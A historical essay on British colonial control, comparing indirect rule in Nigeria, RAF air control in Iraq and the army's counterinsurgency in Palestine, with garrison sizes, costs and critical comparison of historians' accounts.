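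How much each authority could raise depended partly on the wealth of its area, and partly on what kind of African government had existed there and what terms its leaders had reached with the British. In two-thirds of the Gold Coast's local authorities, the people had removed a chief at some point. In the north of that colony, three peoples resisted a British attempt to put them under a single authority. These returns date from four decades after Satiru, and the British had reformed the system several times by then, so they are better evidence of how it developed than of how Lugard first made it work.

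### Chiefs by appointment

All this may have worked only because Northern Nigeria already had strong rulers. Lugard inherited taxes, judges and a hierarchy of officials, and most colonies had no comparable system. Yet the British also relied on customary courts where no such state had existed. Richens reports a correlation of −0.40 between the use of customary courts and the development of states before colonial rule, so if anything the British used these courts more where states had been less developed. Many of the chiefs who ran them owed their positions to colonial rule, and the measure does not distinguish these chiefs from rulers with an older claim.

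Southeastern Nigeria is the best-known example. Most Igbo and Ibibio communities governed themselves through village meetings, elders, and men's and women's associations. The British wanted one man in each area who could give orders, so they gave chosen men written warrants to sit as judges in new local courts. People called them warrant chiefs. They could fine their neighbours and order them to work on the roads, but most had no authority apart from the warrant, and many used it to enrich themselves.

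In 1928 the government began collecting a direct tax from men in the region through the warrant chiefs. In November 1929 a chief at Oloko sent an agent to count people and livestock, and many women thought this meant they would be taxed next. They spread the news through markets and women's associations. Over the following weeks tens of thousands of women surrounded chiefs' houses, demanded the caps the chiefs wore as a badge of office, and attacked local courts across two provinces. Soldiers and police fired on the crowds in several places and killed more than 50 of the women, who had no guns.

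The British call these events the Aba riots, and the Igbo call them the Women's War. The shooting ended the protests but did not make the warrant chiefs more useful as tax collectors. In the early 1930s the government sent officials and anthropologists to find out how the villages had been governed before. It then replaced most of the warrant chiefs with councils and larger courts, whose members the villages helped choose.

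## Iraq, 1920 to 1941: aircraft in place of battalions

In Northern Nigeria the British defeated the emirs and then governed through them. In Iraq, which they took from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War, they replaced the Ottoman government with their own officers and kept a very large army. The historian David Omissi puts the garrison in August 1919 at 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops. Iraq, then called Mesopotamia by the British, had about 3 million people by the usual estimates, so there were about 35 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, more than 40 times India's ratio in 1889.

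Almost every British politician thought this cost too much. By early 1920 the British part of the garrison was down to 14,000, but the occupation still cost about £18 million a year. In February Winston Churchill, minister for both the army and the air force, asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), whether the RAF would take the country over. According to Omissi, Churchill wanted to rely mainly on aircraft dropping gas bombs, and thought that 14,000 soldiers, 10,000 of them Indian, might be enough to support the aircraft. (Historians have found no good evidence that the RAF ever dropped gas in Iraq.) Trenchard's staff proposed ten squadrons, mostly at Baghdad, with the soldiers mainly guarding the airfields.

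Trenchard needed the job because the RAF was less than two years old and the army and navy wanted to divide it between them again. Churchill also kept the task small. According to *Desert Talons* (Rundquist, 2009), he told Trenchard that the force need only keep order inside the country and would not have to stop an invasion. A memorandum of April 1919 (Qatar Digital Library, 1919) had already suggested that three squadrons would let the government halve the number of Indian troops, with no change to the British infantry.

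### Somaliland, January 1920

When Churchill made his offer, the RAF was finishing a small campaign in British Somaliland, on the Horn of Africa. Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, a religious leader whom the British called the Mad Mullah, had fought them there for about twenty years. In *Ruling the Empire out of the Central Blue*, Hall describes four earlier army expeditions against him as expensive and inconclusive. The War Office thought another would take two or three divisions and cost several million pounds.

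The RAF sent twelve light bombers, six of them as a reserve. They attacked Hassan's stone forts from 21 January, and he and his followers soon abandoned them. By mid-February ground troops had rounded up most of his scattered force, and he had escaped to Ethiopia, where he later died. Hall puts the cost of the campaign at £84,000.

The RAF said much less about the ground troops in its publicity. Corum's *Air Control*, a sceptical reassessment in the RAF's own *Air Power Review*, lists them as the Somaliland Camel Corps, the King's African Rifles and a detachment of the Indian army. After the first days of bombing, the aircraft mostly scouted for these troops and supported their attacks. The price also looked low partly because it was set next to the army's estimate, which Hall thinks the War Office exaggerated because it did not want the job.

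Hassan's forts were good targets, much like the river forts in Burma, and bombing drove him out of them quickly. But Churchill wanted the RAF to keep order in Iraq year after year, and a campaign of a few weeks was poor evidence that it could.

### The revolt of 1920

The revolt in Iraq began over a farm loan of about £100. General Aylmer Haldane (1922), who commanded the British forces, says in *The Insurrection in Mesopotamia, 1920* that on 30 June British officials at Rumaithah, a small town on the Euphrates, arrested a sheikh named Sha'alan Abu for not repaying it. He belonged to the Bani Huchaim, a confederation of local tribes. That afternoon his followers killed a guard and freed him. They tore up the railway, and within a week they had surrounded more than 500 soldiers and railway workers in the town.

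Omissi attributes the rising mainly to British taxes. Its leaders were mostly Shia clerics and former Ottoman officials and army officers who had lost power under the British. Corum adds that officials from India had brought in an unfamiliar style of government, and that Britain had not kept its November 1918 promise of self-government. As in Upper Burma, the British had abolished a government and given many of the people who had run it good reason to fight.

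Haldane's list of the tribes that took part adds up to 131,020 armed men. Omissi treats this as the number in the field at the height of the revolt, but the list combines tribes that joined over two months in different parts of the country. Omissi also thinks perhaps half the men had modern rifles, but Haldane counted 16,630 modern rifles and 43,175 old but serviceable ones. By that count, about one man in eight had a modern rifle and more than half had no usable rifle.

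The British had armoured cars, railways and two squadrons of aircraft, but these were less useful than they looked. Irrigation canals blocked the cars, and the tribesmen learned to shoot at their tyres. The rebels damaged the railway so badly that at times Haldane had no locomotive to pull a train of urgently needed reinforcements. Three-quarters of one squadron was away in Persia and in Mosul, in northern Iraq. In late July the rebels ambushed a column drawn mainly from the Manchester Regiment and almost entirely destroyed it.

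Britain had to get help from India, which sent 19 battalions with about 29,400 men. The first reinforcements did not arrive until 7 August, and the fighting lasted until the end of October. A document in the Qatar Digital Library's *Mesopotamia* file records a complaint from the Indian side about this arrangement. The League of Nations had given the mandate, the authority to govern the territory under League supervision, to Britain, not India, yet most of the soldiers were Indian.

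Haldane gives British and Indian losses as 2,269 killed, wounded, missing and captured. Corum's figure of 1,040 killed and missing matches Haldane's table only if it includes 164 prisoners of war. Haldane estimated that 8,450 Arabs had been killed or wounded, but Corum gives that number for the dead alone.

Supporters and opponents of air control both thought the revolt had proved them right. *The Times* argued in August 1920 that air control had failed during the revolt, although nobody had tried it yet. Arnold Wilson, the head of the civil administration, blamed the revolt mainly on cuts to the garrison, which had made the British look weak. He also suspected that earlier bombing had caused deep resentment. Churchill, however, told the Cabinet that aircraft had bombed and machine-gunned the rebels effectively.

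Haldane supported both sides. He praised the aircraft for scouting, carrying messages and supporting troops, but did not believe that aircraft alone could force determined tribes to submit. Yet he told Churchill in June 1921 that with enough aircraft he might have stopped the revolt from spreading beyond Rumaithah (Sluglett, *The Royal Air Force in Iraq*, 1976). Both statements could be true, since frightening one sheikh's followers in the first few days is much easier than defeating a revolt along the whole river. But the second was a guess about what might have happened, and Haldane made it after the government had begun planning to rely on the RAF.

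### How many troops were there?

Histories of the revolt give very different numbers for the British garrison. Most of them agree once it is clear whom they count.

| Troops | Who is included |
|---|---|
| 105,000 | All British and Indian troops in August 1919 |
| 73,000 | All British and Indian troops in Iraq and Persia in mid-1920 |
| 60,200 | The 73,000, minus those in Persia, sick or in transit |
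| 34,200 | The 60,200, minus 26,000 non-combatants |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | Troops free to move to a trouble spot on 1 July 1920 |

Corum uses 60,200 as the number of troops in Iraq when the revolt began, but more than two-fifths of them worked in supply, medical and other support services. None of these figures include the additional 60,000 civilian followers, such as labourers and boat crews. The 34,200 combat troops amounted to about 11 per thousand inhabitants, roughly the ratio in Upper Burma in 1887. Reinforcements from India raised the ratio to about 21 per thousand, close to that of Malaya in 1952. Haldane had few men to send to Rumaithah because the rest were guarding towns, supply lines, Turkish prisoners and refugees.

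The cost estimates vary for similar reasons. Hansard's *Forces in Iraq cost* puts army spending at £45.3 million in the year to March 1920 and £37.1 million the year after, but both totals include Persia. Omissi's £18 million is the yearly rate in early 1920, after large cuts. Corum says British military operations in 1920 cost £40 million. That is close to the army's spending for the whole year, so it probably covers the occupation as well as the revolt.

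### A king and an air marshal

In February 1921 Churchill, who was moving to the Colonial Office, planned a conference in Cairo on Britain's new territories in the Middle East. His notes, in COJS's *Great Britain and Iraq excerpts from Churchill's papers 1921 1922*, put the choice of a ruler for Iraq first, followed by the size of the garrison and the timetable for reducing it. He evidently expected the number of troops Britain needed to depend partly on who governed the country.

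The March conference chose Faisal, a son of the ruler of Mecca. He had led Arab forces against the Ottomans during the war, and the French had driven him out of Syria in 1920. He was an outsider in Iraq, and a Sunni Muslim in a country where most people were Shia. The British organised a referendum that reported 96 per cent in his favour, and he became king in August 1921. Many of his ministers and commanders were Iraqis who had served as Ottoman officers and then joined him. His government therefore employed some men of the kind who had led the 1920 revolt.

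Britain kept control of Iraq's defence and foreign policy. HM Stationery Office's *Treaty of Alliance between Great Britain and Irak* (1925) dates the main treaty to October 1922 and the agreements under it to March 1924. One of these agreements required Iraq to take over its own defence within four years, but British forces stayed much longer.

The Cairo conference also backed Trenchard's plan, and the government adopted it that August. Air Vice-Marshal John Salmond took command of all British forces in Iraq on 1 October 1922. He had eight squadrons, four companies of RAF armoured cars, British and Indian battalions, and the Iraq Levies, locally raised soldiers under British officers. Hansard's *Iraq armed forces cost* gives the strength of these forces each April and their cost for the financial year beginning that month.

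| From April | RAF squadrons | British, Indian and Levy battalions | Iraqi army battalions | Cost to Britain (£ million) | Cost to Iraq (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 5 | 43 | – | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| 1922 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 1923 | 8 | 13 | 3 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 1924 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 1925 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1926 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 1927 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
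| 1928 | 5 | 3 | 7 | – | – |
| 1929 | 5 | 2 | 7 | – | – |

The battalion counts cover only infantry. The British side also had seven cavalry regiments in 1921 and none by 1928, while the Iraqi army had two or three throughout. Five air squadrons and a small force of Levies remained in 1929, three years before Iraq became independent.

Hall says that Salmond had six Indian Army brigades. A brigade usually had three or four battalions, so six brigades would have had at least 18 battalions, more than the table shows for April 1922 or April 1923 even with the Levies included. Corum says that at least one Indian brigade remained until the 1930s, which is hard to reconcile with the two battalions present in 1929. But he is right that Britain never held Iraq with aircraft alone.

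In March 1924 a minister said that the squadrons had let the government cut its ground troops from nine battalions to four in nine months (Hansard 1924). The table shows eight battalions for that April because it includes about four battalions of Levies. Without the Levies, four battalions of 800 men would be about 1.1 soldiers per thousand inhabitants. Corum puts the Levies and police together at 15,000 when the RAF took over, which adds 5 per thousand. Even at the height of air control, Iraq had a much denser garrison than Northern Nigeria, without counting the airmen.

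### What happened to the Bani Huchaim

Air control was supposed to work by making normal life impossible until people gave in. The government summoned a tribe's sheikhs and stated its demands. If they did not comply, aircraft dropped leaflets warning the villagers to leave, then bombed their villages. Horne, in *The RAF in Command*, quotes Salmond's explanation that the pressure came from daily interruption rather than casualties. Aircraft could knock roofs off houses, stop farmers from ploughing, burn winter stores and kill livestock for as long as it took. The villagers could hardly fight back, and Horne puts RAF deaths from enemy action in Iraq at 14 in ten years.

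In June 1921 Churchill told the High Commissioner, Percy Cox, that aircraft could be used to enforce order, but must not bomb people to collect taxes or enforce other purely administrative demands. Lord Curzon, a former foreign secretary, doubted there was any real difference between bombing people for not paying taxes and bombing them for refusing to come and explain why they hadn't paid. An operation against the Bani Huchaim two years later showed why he was sceptical.

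In the autumn of 1923 the authorities tried to collect taxes around Samawah, on the Euphrates, for the first time in many years. Sluglett found no sign of serious disorder, and British officers were travelling freely through the area. One of them was John Glubb, a Special Service Officer who gathered intelligence on the ground for the RAF. He reported that the tribes were extremely poor and short of water. A powerful sheikh upstream had diverted their canals. Sluglett calls him Shal'lan abu Chon, and he appears to be the man whose arrest over a debt set off the revolt in 1920.

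Glubb advised the government to talk to the tribal leaders and make what changes it could. But a British administrator in nearby Diwaniyah was already recommending punishment for not paying taxes. Iraqi soldiers and police moved into position well before anyone proposed summoning the sheikhs. The Interior Ministry warned officials not to make payment the main condition, because any bombing had to be "for defiance of Government orders and not to increase the exchequer". Another intelligence officer toured the area and heard the same complaints Glubb had heard.

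In late November the government gave the sheikhs of several tribes 48 hours to come to Samawah and leave money as a guarantee of good behaviour. Three came, and two admitted they had long since lost control of their people. They could not provide the guarantees. The RAF then bombed the area for two weeks, killing 144 people and wounding an unknown number.

The air commander admitted in his report afterwards that it had seemed necessary to wait for a definite act of disobedience before punishing the tribes. A senior officer at the Air Ministry in London wanted this passage removed before other departments saw the report. He feared readers might think the RAF had forced an unnecessary quarrel on people in a quiet district.

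Newton retells what seems to be the same episode in *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons*, drawing on an interview Glubb gave in 1979. In this version, Glubb spent two days with the sheikhs, heard about the water and told them he had been mapping their villages for the bombers. They still refused to report to the authorities. The next day he led the aircraft to the villages, the people scattered, and bombs hit the sheikhs' houses. The sheikhs then came in, and he helped arrange a fairer division of the water, after which they could pay. Newton mentions no deaths.

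Newton also repeats Salmond's story that 42 sheikhs were summoned to Samawah and only one came. In his telling, the others all gave in within a day after a show of force and a leaflet drop, without any bombing. The story may describe an earlier occasion or be another version of the same one. Sluglett's account of the winter of 1923 is safer to rely on because he used letters and reports from the time.

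The bombing frightened people for years. In 1925 a squadron helped small parties of police to count the tribes' sheep for the animal tax, and nobody resisted. An intelligence officer wrote in 1930 that whole sections of the tribes might have helped their relatives against the police if they had not feared the aircraft. So air control could make people pay taxes, at least where they were poor, lived in the open and had nowhere to hide. But the government did not seriously try to exercise authority there again until nearly two years after the bombing, and Sluglett argues that bombing had become a substitute for administration.

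The RAF described its methods more gently as criticism grew in London. According to Corum, a draft of its guidance for Iraq said that four or five aircraft could nearly wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. Drafts written after Labour came to power in 1924 emphasised warnings and damage to property. Corum doubts that officers always gave the warnings. The bombing was also not very accurate. Of 182 bombs dropped on the Indian frontier in November 1928, 102 missed their target villages.

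### Officers, Levies and sheikhs

Pilots could not tell from the air which villages had refused to pay their taxes, so they relied on Special Service Officers to tell them. Newton argues that these officers made air control work, and that historians have given the aircraft too much of the credit. The officers lived in the districts, often alone, learned Arabic and visited the sheikhs. They passed on the government's threats, settled disputes and chose the targets. One of them, H. P. W. Hutson, was the only Englishman in Fallujah and made friends with many of the younger men.

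The historian Priya Satia, in *Spies in Arabia* (2008), also puts intelligence at the centre of air control but takes a much darker view of it. She argues that British agents saw Arabia as a mysterious place that Europeans could understand only by intuition, and that such ideas helped make bombing seem suitable for its people. Newton thinks the officers were better informed. They had detailed handbooks and language courses, and he considers it a myth that they prepared by reading novels and the *Arabian Nights*.

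The Bani Huchaim case gives each of them some support. Glubb knew exactly why the tribes could not pay, so ignorance was not the problem there. His superiors used his maps but ignored his advice. Elsewhere the information was less reliable, and Corum thinks aircraft sometimes bombed friendly villages because one valley looked much like another.

The Levies guarded the airfields and did much of the fighting on the ground. At first they included Arabs and Kurds, but by the late 1920s most were Assyrians, a Christian people whom the war had driven from their homes in the mountains of Turkey. Wilson (1931) says in *Loyalties* that the British organised Assyrian battalions to keep order among the Kurds. They were recruited locally, but most Iraqis regarded them as outsiders, so their loyalty was weak evidence of whether Iraqis accepted British rule.

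In the summer of 1932, most of the Assyrian Levies threatened to leave the force together because they feared what Iraqi independence would mean for them. The RAF flew in a British battalion from Egypt to take their place until the dispute was over. Aircraft could bring in replacements quickly, but the airfields still needed infantry to guard them.

Ordinary government depended on Iraqis. A British handbook in the Qatar Digital Library's *Iraq and the Persian Gulf* lists 86 British and Indian staff in the Finance Ministry in 1920, 14 in 1925 and 4 in 1930. In the countryside the government relied on sheikhs to collect taxes and keep their followers quiet, and rewarded them with land and influence. The two sheikhs at Samawah who admitted they could not control their tribes were a problem for the government, because bombing a village could make a sheikh comply only if his followers obeyed him.

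### Where the savings came from

Britain's spending on its forces in Iraq fell from £20.7 million in 1921–22 to £2.1 million in 1927–28. Hansard's table shows that it did not fall to £4 million until 1925–26. Horne claims that the RAF cut the cost from about £23 million to about £4 million within a year of taking control, but he dates the takeover to October 1921, a year too early, and so credits the RAF with cuts made under the army.

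Nearly three-quarters of the fall between 1921–22 and 1927–28 came in the first year, and the RAF was in command for only the second half of that year. The infantry had fallen from 43 battalions to 15 by April 1922, six months before Salmond took over. Many of the 43 were probably reinforcements sent to fight the revolt, and they could now go home. Haldane's troops had spent the winter after the revolt collecting rifles and ammunition, under orders to destroy villages that did not hand theirs in. Some of the quiet that followed therefore resulted from a large and brutal army campaign.

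The RAF's supporters can fairly reply that Iraq already had three more squadrons in April 1922 than a year earlier, and that the government could withdraw battalions because it expected aircraft to do some of their work. Their best evidence comes from April 1922 to April 1924, when the British side shrank by another seven battalions while the number of squadrons stayed the same and the Iraqi army gained only one battalion. The eight squadrons probably did replace some infantry in those years, but Hansard's *Forces in Iraq cost* shows spending on the air force rising from £1.3 million in 1921–22 to £3.6 million in 1923–24.

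After 1926, aircraft are a less convincing explanation for the shrinking garrison. The number of squadrons fell from eight to five, and the number of British, Indian and Levy battalions from eight to two. Britain was withdrawing both, so it was no longer replacing infantry with aircraft. The Iraqi army and police took over more of the work, and Iraq paid for more of it.

Corum and Hall say that the British also saved money by making India pay for the Indian troops. Hansard's table includes spending on Indian troops in the British total, so this arrangement probably explains little of the recorded fall. Iraq's contribution rose by about £0.7 million over the six years, equal to 4 per cent of what Britain saved.

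The alternative explanation is that Faisal's government made the smaller garrison possible. In 1920 the British had tried to tax the country through their own officials, and needed more than 60,000 combat troops to put down the revolt that followed. After 1921 a king, his ministers and the sheikhs had something to lose if British rule collapsed, and there was no revolt on the scale of 1920 during the rest of the mandate. But the new government could not survive on its own. Leo Amery, the minister for the colonies, said in 1925 that Faisal's authority was "entirely due to British aeroplanes". Amery was defending the policy, but Sluglett, who was very critical of it, agreed that without the RAF the government would have found it very hard to control the country.

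Faisal became king just as the extra squadrons were arriving, so the effects of the two cannot be completely separated. The aircraft could punish a district but could not assess its taxes or judge its disputes. That work required the king's officials, who could not do it in places that refused to let them in. Most of the initial saving came from the end of an expensive war. The later saving depended on both the aircraft and an Iraqi government.

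### Sheikh Mahmud and the Kurds

Air control worked least well in the Kurdish mountains. Sheikh Mahmud, a leader from Sulaimaniya, revolted in 1919, and the British defeated and exiled him. They then let him return because they wanted his help against Turkey, which still claimed the north, but he negotiated with the Turks and fought the British.

Corum reports that the RAF bombed Sulaimaniya for several months with no visible effect on the morale of Mahmud and his supporters. His men hid their camps and moved at night, so pilots often failed to find them. An army officer who took part thought the RAF consistently exaggerated how many rebels it had killed. The British eventually hunted Mahmud with light mounted columns, while aircraft scouted ahead and attacked when the soldiers had found him. It took three years to force him into Iran.

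He came back in October 1930, after an election in Kurdistan led to riots. This time the Iraqi army sent two mounted columns, and the British forbade bombing villages because they thought it would win him more supporters. He gave up in the spring of 1931. That winter another Kurdish leader, Sheikh Ahmed of Barzan, held out for months against three battalions, artillery, police and the RAF before he fled to Turkey.

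Air control in Iraq was most effective against people who were asking for very little. The Bani Huchaim mainly wanted water and lower taxes, and a village bombed over a tax could end the bombing by paying it. Mahmud wanted Kurdish self-rule and did not accept the government at all, so he could not end the bombing as easily, and he could also hide in the mountains.

### The coup of 1941

Iraq became independent in 1932. Under a treaty signed two years earlier, the RAF kept two air bases but was no longer supposed to help the government keep internal order. But when tribes on the Euphrates revolted over land in 1935, the Iraqi army urgently asked the RAF for help. A British adviser believed that RAF reconnaissance flights had kept the revolt from spreading by convincing the tribes that Britain was on the government's side.

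In April 1941, four Iraqi colonels put Rashid Ali al-Gaylani, a politician hostile to Britain, in power. The pro-British regent, who ruled for Faisal's young grandson, fled. The army backed the coup. The British had trained and armed it to replace their own battalions. Like the Bengal Army in 1857, it had modern weapons similar to those of British troops. It also had dozens of aircraft, some newer than those the RAF kept in Iraq.

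At the end of April roughly 9,000 Iraqi soldiers with artillery surrounded the RAF base at Habbaniya, west of Baghdad. The base had a flying school, about 2,200 soldiers and airmen, and only a few modern aircraft. About half of the defenders were Levies, mostly Assyrians. On 2 May instructors and pupils began bombing the besiegers in converted training aircraft, and after four days the Iraqis withdrew. Air power had defeated an army in the open, but Rashid Ali still held Baghdad.

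Britain then reconquered the country with ground troops. Indian soldiers had landed at Basra in April, and another force crossed the desert from Palestine with help from Transjordan's army, the Arab Legion. The Legion's commander, John Glubb, had mapped villages for the RAF in 1923. The Levies helped to capture Fallujah, and Rashid Ali fled at the end of May. The British restored the regent but waited outside Baghdad, partly so that he would not seem to owe his return to foreign soldiers. On 1 and 2 June rioters in the city killed about 180 Jews before Iraqi troops stopped them. British forces remained in Iraq until 1947.

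## Palestine, 1936 to 1939: air control gives way to a large army

Britain also took Palestine from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. According to Omissi, it set up air control there in 1922, the year the RAF took command in Iraq. The garrison in Iraq then shrank for years, but by the end of 1938 a general in Palestine commanded more than 20,000 soldiers against a revolt among an Arab population of about a million.

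The revolt was mainly about Jewish immigration. Britain's mandate required it to help establish a Jewish national home in a country where nearly nine in ten people were Arab in 1922. More than 60,000 Jewish immigrants arrived in 1935 alone, as persecution in Europe grew worse. Arab leaders wanted Britain to stop Jewish immigration and land sales to Jews, and to set up a government answerable to the Arab majority.

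### The riots of 1929

Palestine was quiet for most of the 1920s, and Britain cut the garrison. By the usual accounts, fewer than 100 troops remained in August 1929, along with a few aircraft and armoured cars and about 1,500 police, of whom fewer than 300 were British. That month a dispute over Jewish prayer at the Western Wall in Jerusalem led to riots in several towns. Hebron had one British police officer and a few dozen policemen, nearly all of them Arab. A crowd killed more than 60 Jews there in a few hours.

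Pilots could do little about this, because the attackers and their victims were in the same streets and houses. Aircraft were more useful as transport and flew in the first few dozen soldiers from Egypt. About 130 Jews and nearly as many Arabs died in the riots. Afterwards Britain kept two infantry battalions in Palestine, still under air force command, so air control already needed more infantry several years before the revolt.

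### Strikers, snipers and saboteurs

Shindler (2020), in *Britain's Pacification of Palestine*, dates the start of the revolt to the killing of two Jews, Zvi Danenburg and Israel Hazan, in April 1936. Reprisals and riots followed, and Arab leaders called a general strike. Their leading figure was Hajj Amin al-Husayni, the Mufti (chief Muslim cleric) of Jerusalem. Oren Kessler, in Mosaic's *The Arab Revolt against the British That Created the Israel-Palestinian Conflict* (2023), calls the six-month strike one of the longest in modern history.

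In Iraq the RAF had made people obey by disrupting their normal lives. This method was ill suited to the strike in Palestine, where the strikers had already stopped their own work and trade. Bombing a street of striking shopkeepers in Jaffa would only have closed more shops. The government got around the strike partly by relying on Jewish workers and traders, and it let Tel Aviv build its own jetty when Jaffa's port stopped working.

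Snipers used the narrow lanes of Jaffa's old city, where the police could hardly go. In June 1936 aircraft dropped leaflets telling the residents to leave, much as they did before bombing a village in Iraq. Army engineers on the ground then blew up more than 200 buildings, leaving perhaps 6,000 people homeless. The government said it was improving the town, but its own Chief Justice criticised it for hiding the real reason.

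In the countryside, rebels cut telephone wires, mined roads and shot at convoys, then went home, where pilots could not tell them from other farmers. Aircraft also had less of an advantage over infantry than in Iraq, because Palestine covered only about 10,000 square miles and lorries could bring soldiers close to most villages within hours. Once there, soldiers could search a house or arrest one man, which pilots could not do.

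Air Commodore Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF in Palestine and would later lead Britain's bombers against Germany, still wanted to use air control. Corum reports that Harris proposed dropping one 250- or 500-pound bomb on every village "that speaks out of turn". The army refused. Corum thinks this saved the RAF from a very public failure, because its bombers often missed and would sooner or later have flattened the wrong village, and Palestine had good communications with the outside world.

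Aircraft protected convoys and supported soldiers. *Military Lessons of the Arab Rebellion in Palestine 1936* (British Forces in Palestine, 1938), the army's report, describes an emergency wireless signal, "XX", for use under fire. The bases at Ramleh, Gaza and Samakh each kept one aircraft ready to answer it. These aircraft were useful against rebel bands that stayed to fight, but someone on the ground usually had to find the bands first.

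### From 2,000 soldiers to more than 20,000

In 1936 Air Vice-Marshal Richard Peirse commanded the forces under the High Commissioner, Sir Arthur Wauchope, who was nominal commander-in-chief. By August, according to an archive summary by King's College London, Peirse and his colleagues were discussing martial law, air attacks and the need for more troops from Egypt and Britain. That month Fawzi al-Qawuqji, an experienced Arab soldier, arrived to command the rebels. Hughes (2026), in *Fawzi al-Qawuqji's moment in Palestine*, says al-Qawuqji's organisation impressed British soldiers.

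Lieutenant-General John Dill took over on 8 September, which ended 14 years of air force command. JTA's *Gen. Dill Establishes Headquarters in Jerusalem*, a news agency report from that month, says that Wauchope had favoured conciliating the Arab leaders and that 15,000 more troops were on their way, which would double the garrison.

| Date | Troops | Per thousand Arabs | Per thousand inhabitants |
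|---|---|---|---|
| August 1929 | under 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| April 1936 | about 2,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| June 1936 | about 8,000 | 8 | 6 |
| Late 1936 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 21 to 32 | 15 to 22 |
| April 1938 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Winter of 1938–39 | 20,000 to 25,000 | 20 to 25 | 14 to 17 |

The ratios assume about 0.8 million Arabs in a total population of 0.95 million in 1929, 0.95 million in 1.35 million in 1936, and 1 million in 1.45 million in 1938. The ratio for Arabs alone better measures the force Britain used against the revolt, because most Jews then sided with the government. The ratio for all inhabitants is easier to compare with those for the other territories.

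The figures for April and June 1936 come from JTA's *Reorganization of Palestine Forces Completed* (1936), which says the 8,000 troops in June were about four times the garrison at the outbreak. JTA's *General Dill to Leave Palestine* (1937) says Dill had nearly 30,000 troops, but historians usually give about 20,000. The strike may have ended before all the reinforcements arrived. The April 1938 figure is an estimate based on the two brigades listed in British Military History's *British Forces in Palestine 1938* (2018).

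The strike ended in October 1936, after neighbouring Arab rulers appealed to the strikers and as the orange harvest approached. Qawuqji's men left the country undefeated, and Britain sent most of its reinforcements home. In July 1937 a royal commission recommended dividing Palestine into a Jewish and an Arab state. The revolt resumed that September, when gunmen killed Lewis Andrews, the senior British official in Galilee. The Mufti fled to Lebanon. Corum estimates there were 5,000 rebels at the start of the revolt and 15,000 by 1938.

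### Losing the Arab police

Arab government employees sympathised with many of the rebels' aims. In June 1936, 137 senior Arab officials and judges signed a memorandum blaming the unrest on broken British promises and asking the government to suspend Jewish immigration. Most stayed in their jobs, but many gave part of their pay to the strike fund, and the government could no longer assume that they supported it against the rebels.

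The police were a more urgent problem. Peirse wrote of disaffection among Arab policemen as early as the summer of 1936. Rebels murdered Arab detectives and informers, and threatened others and their families. In 1938 rebels seized rifles from several rural police stations, sometimes with little resistance, and the government disarmed many of its Arab policemen. It recruited more men in Britain, few of whom knew any Arabic, and by the usual estimates the number of British police grew from under 1,000 in 1936 to about 3,000 in 1939.

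By the summer of 1938 the government controlled little outside the towns. Queen's Royal Surreys' *The Middle East*, a regimental history, says that the rebels ran local postal services with their own stamps and set up courts with their own judges. Yet the British were still winning most of the fighting. By Corum's figures, 1,138 rebels and 69 British died in 1938, or about 16 rebels for each Briton.

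### Searches, fines and passes

The army could not send large reinforcements until October 1938, after the Munich agreement had put off a war with Germany. The army then took over most of the government's work. Hughes (2016), in *Palestinian Collaboration with the British*, describes how officers classified villages as good, moderate or bad. In bad villages, soldiers wrecked houses and food stores during searches, took livestock and detained men. They also imposed fines and blew up homes. In the village of Tira, people responded to a £2,000 fine by leaving with what they could carry.

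Possessing a single bullet could bring a death sentence, and the government hanged more than 100 Arabs during the revolt. Soldiers forced prisoners to ride at the front of convoys so that rebels would not mine the road. At Halhul in May 1939, troops held men in a cage in the sun with very little water until they handed over rifles, and at least eight of them died.

From November 1938 men needed an identity pass to travel by road or rail. The rebels forbade Arabs to carry the passes, and for some weeks much Arab traffic stopped. But farmers had to sell their crops and townspeople needed food, so the boycott failed. A self-sufficient village in the Kurdish mountains could have done without passes much more easily.

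The government also armed Jews. By 1939 some 15,000 or more were serving as auxiliary police, many of them part-time, guarding settlements, railways and roads. Adding them and the British police to the winter garrison gives 38 to 43 men per thousand Arabs, or 26 to 30 per thousand inhabitants. Even the second range is above Malaya's 20 per thousand in 1952.

The most aggressive Jewish auxiliaries served in the Special Night Squads, a small force in Galilee under Captain Orde Wingate, a British officer and committed Zionist. British soldiers and Jewish policemen in the squads ambushed rebels and raided villages at night, and protected the oil pipeline from Iraq. Senior officers distrusted the squads and, according to Hughes, shut them down and forced Wingate to leave Palestine. The loyalty of the Jewish auxiliaries, like that of the Assyrian Levies in Iraq, did not reflect what most people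 thought of British rule. Arming the auxiliaries probably confirmed many Arabs' belief that Britain had sided with the Jews.

### The peace bands

Britain's Arab allies were mostly opponents of the Mufti. The Nashashibis, a leading Jerusalem family, had long competed with his family, the Husaynis, for office and influence. During 1938 Fakhri Nashashibi helped organise armed groups, which supporters called peace bands, to fight the rebels.

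The best-known commander was Fakhri Abd al-Hadi, who had fought the British in 1936 and was living in Damascus without money. The British consul there, Gilbert MacKereth, paid him monthly and offered him an amnesty. In September 1938 Druze fighters in British pay escorted him back to his village, Arraba, in the centre of the rebel area. His men received £6 a month, while most rebels received between £1.50 and £4. At that rate, the 60 men he had by December would have cost £360 a month, as much as 24 British constables.

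The bands were useful to the British mainly because they knew the rebels. They identified suspects from the backs of army lorries, pointed out hiding places and helped find and kill Abd al-Rahim al-Hajj Muhammad, one of the main rebel commanders, in March 1939. They also robbed villages and pursued old feuds. While Abd al-Hadi was fighting the rebels, his family was negotiating for him to rejoin them in return for £12,000 and a senior command. In March 1939 the army put Arraba under curfew because his men were stealing cattle and whipping villagers.

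On 18 December 1938 some 3,000 people gathered at Yatta, near Hebron, for a public meeting in support of the government. Major-General Richard O'Connor, Lieutenant-General Robert Haining's deputy in the field, spoke from the back of an army vehicle. The organisers had provided transport and promised loans, seeds and animals. Edward Keith-Roach, a British district commissioner, heard Nashashibi telling the people behind him to clap louder. Another Englishman heard a man ask Nashashibi about their money. Several village elders said afterwards that they had been tricked into coming, and declared their loyalty to the Mufti.

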